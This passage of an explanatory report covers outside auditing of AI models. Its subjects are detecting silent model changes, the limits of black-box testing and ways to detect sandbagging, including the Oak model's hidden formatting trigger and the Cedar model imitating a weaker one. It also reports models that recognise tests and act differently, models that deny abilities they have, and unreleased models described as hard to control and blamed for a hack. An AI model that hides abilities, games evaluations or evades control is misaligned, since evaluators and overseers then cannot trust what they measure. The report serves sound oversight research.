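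Even a correct alarm does not reveal what the model learned. Training a model to translate French could produce the same power trace as training one to design toxins or training one on a rival's copied replies. An operator can also make an existing model more capable without training it, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem, and a meter would record this as inference.

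## What questioning a model from outside shows about concealed abilities

Anyone with an account can question a publicly available model. This is a good way to find out whether a company has changed the model, but a much worse way to find out what the model can do. A poor answer may mean that the model lacks an ability, that the tester asked badly, or that the model has the ability and is concealing it. Companies also keep some models for their own use, and outsiders can't question those.

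### Noticing that a model has changed

Customers often don't know when the model behind a service changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their worst they affected 16% of requests to one model.

A tester can look for changes to a model by sending it the same prompts at intervals and checking whether the answers still come from the same distribution. At a temperature of zero, the least random setting, a model should always pick the most probable next token. For most prompts, one token is far more probable than the rest, so a small change to the weights doesn't change the answer. Chauvin and colleagues therefore look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied. Small variations in the computation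 then determine which token appears, and even a tiny change to the model can make it pick the same one every time.

Their method, B3IT, has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that don't always get the same first token.
2. Send each of the five 50 times, to record which answers appear and how often.
3. At every later check, send each of them three times and compare the answers with the record.

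In a simplified version, an unchanged model gives each of two answers half the time. Three new answers to one prompt will all be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so a test with one prompt would often give a false alarm. All five prompts will do this by chance only once in 4⁵ = 1,024 checks on average, but hourly checks would still produce about nine false alarms a year. Waiting for two such results in a row reduces this to about one in 120 years, if the checks are independent.

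Chauvin and colleagues tested the method, B3IT, on nine small open-weight models that they had altered by further training, deleting weights or adding noise. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, B3IT had a 90% chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one. The best competing text-only method scored 61% at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 88%. B3IT scored 87% even when the change was a single step of training.

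They then checked 53 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) once a day for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this test. Together AI's change log confirmed one change, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different one, and may explain two more. Nobody has confirmed the other five, so anywhere from one to all eight of the detected changes could be real, and the number of missed changes is unknown. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found no usable border inputs for about a fifth.

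Some services also report token probabilities, though most endpoints don't. With these probabilities, one input token and one output token are enough to detect a single step of training, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

Identifying which model is answering is a related problem. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a system that used eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. It also cites research that found such tests unreliable when a provider makes a subtle substitution, such as sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers complicate the test because they also alter the answers when they change the temperature or add hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes substitution from these changes by looking for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely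 to write, since a change of settings mainly shifts the replies as a group.

### Why an ability is harder to find than a change

A change detector compares a model's current answers with its earlier ones. A difference on any prompt counts, so the tester can choose the prompts most likely to show one, even if they are meaningless. But the result doesn't reveal what changed, because new hacking skills, a new safety rule and a different type of processor could all produce the same result.

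To find an ability, a tester has to ask for it in a way that lets the model use it, and the model has to try. A test score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks can solve at least those 30, unless it cheated, but it might solve 60 with better instructions, better tools or more time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the filters on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits may stop a tester from asking enough questions.

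Rare behaviour is a problem even if the model isn't hiding anything. Suppose one request in a million brings out a dangerous behaviour. A tester who sends 1,000 random requests will see it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%

If a model shows a behaviour about once in a million requests, a tester would need about 693,000 requests for an even chance of seeing it and, by the rule of three, about 3 million for a 95% chance. A service that answered 100 million requests a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times a day, so its users are likely to see it long before the tester does.

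Good testers target their questions instead of asking at random. Suppose a behaviour appears in one in 100 requests about one subject and in no other requests. If that subject accounts for one request in 10,000, the behaviour appears in only one in a million requests overall, but 1,000 questions about the subject will find it with a probability of 99.996%.

Testers can target their questions when they know which danger they are looking for, such as help with weapons or break-ins. A public incident or a user's complaint may also point to a particular behaviour. Testers are much less likely to find a behaviour if somebody chose the condition that triggers it to keep it hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called Oak that did badly on hacking tasks when its tool list had the usual four-space indentation, and well when the indentation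 was two spaces. A tester could ask thousands of well-chosen hacking questions in the normal format and never see Oak's full ability.

### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals what it can do. A dishonest developer might train a model to fail a regulator's tests. Taylor and colleagues point out that sandbagging could also arise by accident, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only suppresses it.

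One method that needs only questions and answers comes from clinical psychology. On a four-option test, somebody who knows nothing should score about 25%. A score of 10 out of 100 is very unlikely by chance and suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models told to underperform, but they didn't score below chance. One of them, Llama-3-8B, instead favoured answers in a particular position. That preference can also be a clue to deliberate underperformance, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answers of a weaker one.

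Observers can also ask the same question in several ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* argues that a model pretending to lack an ability (sandbagging) makes less consistent mistakes than one that really lacks it, because it has to decide each time how to look weak. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found that this kind of consistency check had 67% recall at a false-positive rate of 5%. If those rates held for whole models and one model in 100 was sandbagging, about 12% of the alarms would be correct.

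Lin and colleagues also found a flaw in a rival method, which trains a classifier on deceptive and honest text. The classifier's recall was 89% when the deceptive and honest answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model. It had learned to recognise the models instead of the deception. A high score in this field therefore means little unless the researchers have tested the method on deceptive and honest answers from the same model.

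*Playing Dumb* asked models biosecurity questions both as formal test items and as casual queries. When the models were instructed to sandbag, their accuracy differed by more than 50% between the two versions. Comparing the versions can therefore expose a model that underperforms only on what looks like a test, but these models were sandbagging as instructed and had no reason to hide the pattern.

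The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the hardest published trial, the one that included Oak, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find them by reading transcripts, asking questions and using probes to check the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It then had another 80 hours in which it could train the models further. The percentages are the blue team's estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

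| Model | What the red team had made | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. This training might also defeat consistency checks, since Cedar could copy the weaker model instead of working out how to look weak each time.

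The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them. Further training worked best. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, and the blue team missed Oak in the second phase only because it ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. The trial had five models and one blue team, too few to estimate reliable error rates. It also simulated a developer who sets out to deceive, and a model that began sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch.

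Models' answers about whether they are concealing abilities are unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. An ordinary Llama model falsely confessed on three questions, and a smaller one on six. A model called Cedar denied having a password that unlocked its abilities, though it had one.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes another method that requires further training. The researchers train a model on invented documents until it believes that a harmless data-analysis test measures whether it could falsify research. If its score then drops, the model is willing to sandbag, whether or not it has done so on a real test.

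How often released models sandbag is unknown. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reported no overt signs of it in recent testing runs. This is mildly reassuring, but the trial above shows that a team can examine a model closely and miss that it is sandbagging.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested doesn't need a password to conceal an ability. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Depending on the model, there was a 76% to 89% chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The newest model from each company did better than that company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and Anthropic has since replaced it, so current models are probably better at recognizing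 tests.

These figures measure what models can notice when asked, but what they notice unprompted is harder to measure from outside. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites evidence from a Claude model's internal activity, which showed signs of recognising a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. In one test of Claude Opus 4.7, the model mentioned suspecting that it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts. An outsider can see only the suspicions a model writes down, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats these as a lower bound.

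Some companies show outsiders little of a model's reasoning, which makes even that bound hard to establish. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, found no sign in Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries that it suspected a test, and OpenAI's models returned their reasoning too rarely to judge whether they did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which showed more of its reasoning, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others.

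If the suspicion caused that difference, its effect on the measured rate of unsafe actions would depend on how often it occurred. With suspicion in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate would be 36%, close to the 39% expected in real use. With suspicion in every episode, it would be 24%, more than a third below the rate expected in real use. But the suspicion may not be the cause. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, but it still took the unsafe action.

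Other evidence is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a reasoning model behaved much the same whether or not it said it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. This changed the models' behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied. Li and colleagues note that a model might even behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

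Outside testers find it hard to correct their results for a model recognising the test, because they don't know how often this happened or whether it raised or lowered the score. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Records of real use avoid this problem, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests don't bring out.

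### Models that outsiders cannot query

None of these methods works on a model that a company keeps to itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

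Published results are the most solid of the few indirect signs available to outsiders. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Experts can check a proof, and a correct one shows that the ability existed by the date of publication. But the company chooses what to publish and when, so outsiders can't tell how long it had the ability beforehand, and a company that wanted secrecy would publish nothing. A proof is also weak evidence about other abilities, such as designing a toxin.

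Accidents can reveal abilities that a company hasn't chosen to disclose. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face. The hack revealed what the models could do, but only after they had done it to a victim.

Of these signs, only staff accounts can cover what a company would prefer to keep quiet. Two dozen sources are much better than one, though they may have been repeating each other, and readers can't check what they say. Some of them want training to stop, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. The companies' replies lend the report some support. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that such models exist.

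Hiring and computing purchases are weaker evidence because they have too many possible explanations. A company might recruit biologists to build a dangerous ability or to build the safeguards against it. It might buy 100,000 processors to train a secret model or to serve more customers. Purchases help set an upper limit on what a company could train, since a very large model requires many processors, but they don't show whether it has trained one. An inspector who measured the company's power use would learn more.

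### The argument over access

Charnock and colleagues argue that tests miss fewer dangerous abilities when evaluators have deeper access to a model than questioning alone provides. They distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model and get little other information. At the middle level, they also see some internal data, such as token probabilities. At the highest, they can examine all the model's activity and train it further. Evaluators also need enough time, and two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that in practice developers still decide what access to give.

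In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what inside access adds and found that it depends on the question. The score for the two deception audits is the chance of ranking a bad case above a good one.

- To detect lies by a large language model, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 90%. One with 100 transcripts and a single layer of the model's internal activity scored 92%, and one with that layer and all 3,000 scored 98%.
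- To detect a company that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, an auditor who saw only a small model's yes-or-no output scored 50%, no better than guessing, however many queries they sent. Full internal access raised the average to about 69%.
- When an auditor estimated how differently a small model treats two groups, more queries reduced the error far more than internal access did.

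Even with full access to the model's internals and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 67% on new kinds of lies, compared with 99% on the kind they had trained on.

Companies have reasons to refuse evaluators internal access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and that supervising evaluators takes staff time, but they think companies can manage these risks as other industries do.

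A company that grants access can set the terms. When three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, they had to keep to seven agreed questions, according to Goyal and colleagues. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report says otherwise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

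Pressure for better terms of access has grown. In September, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that more than 100 experts had signed a public letter calling for more independent oversight. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said they would welcome outside evaluators, and *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes the conditions experts set in reply.

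Outside testers don't have to negotiate access with the company, so it can't choose their questions, limit their work to six days or edit their findings. Many independent groups can also repeat the tests. But outside tests cover only the public product and can seldom rule anything out. The case for inside access is much stronger for concealed abilities and unreleased models, provided that auditors can train the models and publish what they find.

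The two kinds of test could also support each other. An auditor with inside access can examine a model only at one time, and the company may change it a week later. If the auditor recorded the model's answers to a few border inputs, outsiders could check every hour, for a few dollars a year, whether customers were still getting the model that had passed. A change in the answers would often have an innocent cause, such as a safety update, but it would give the auditor a reason to ask the company what had changed.
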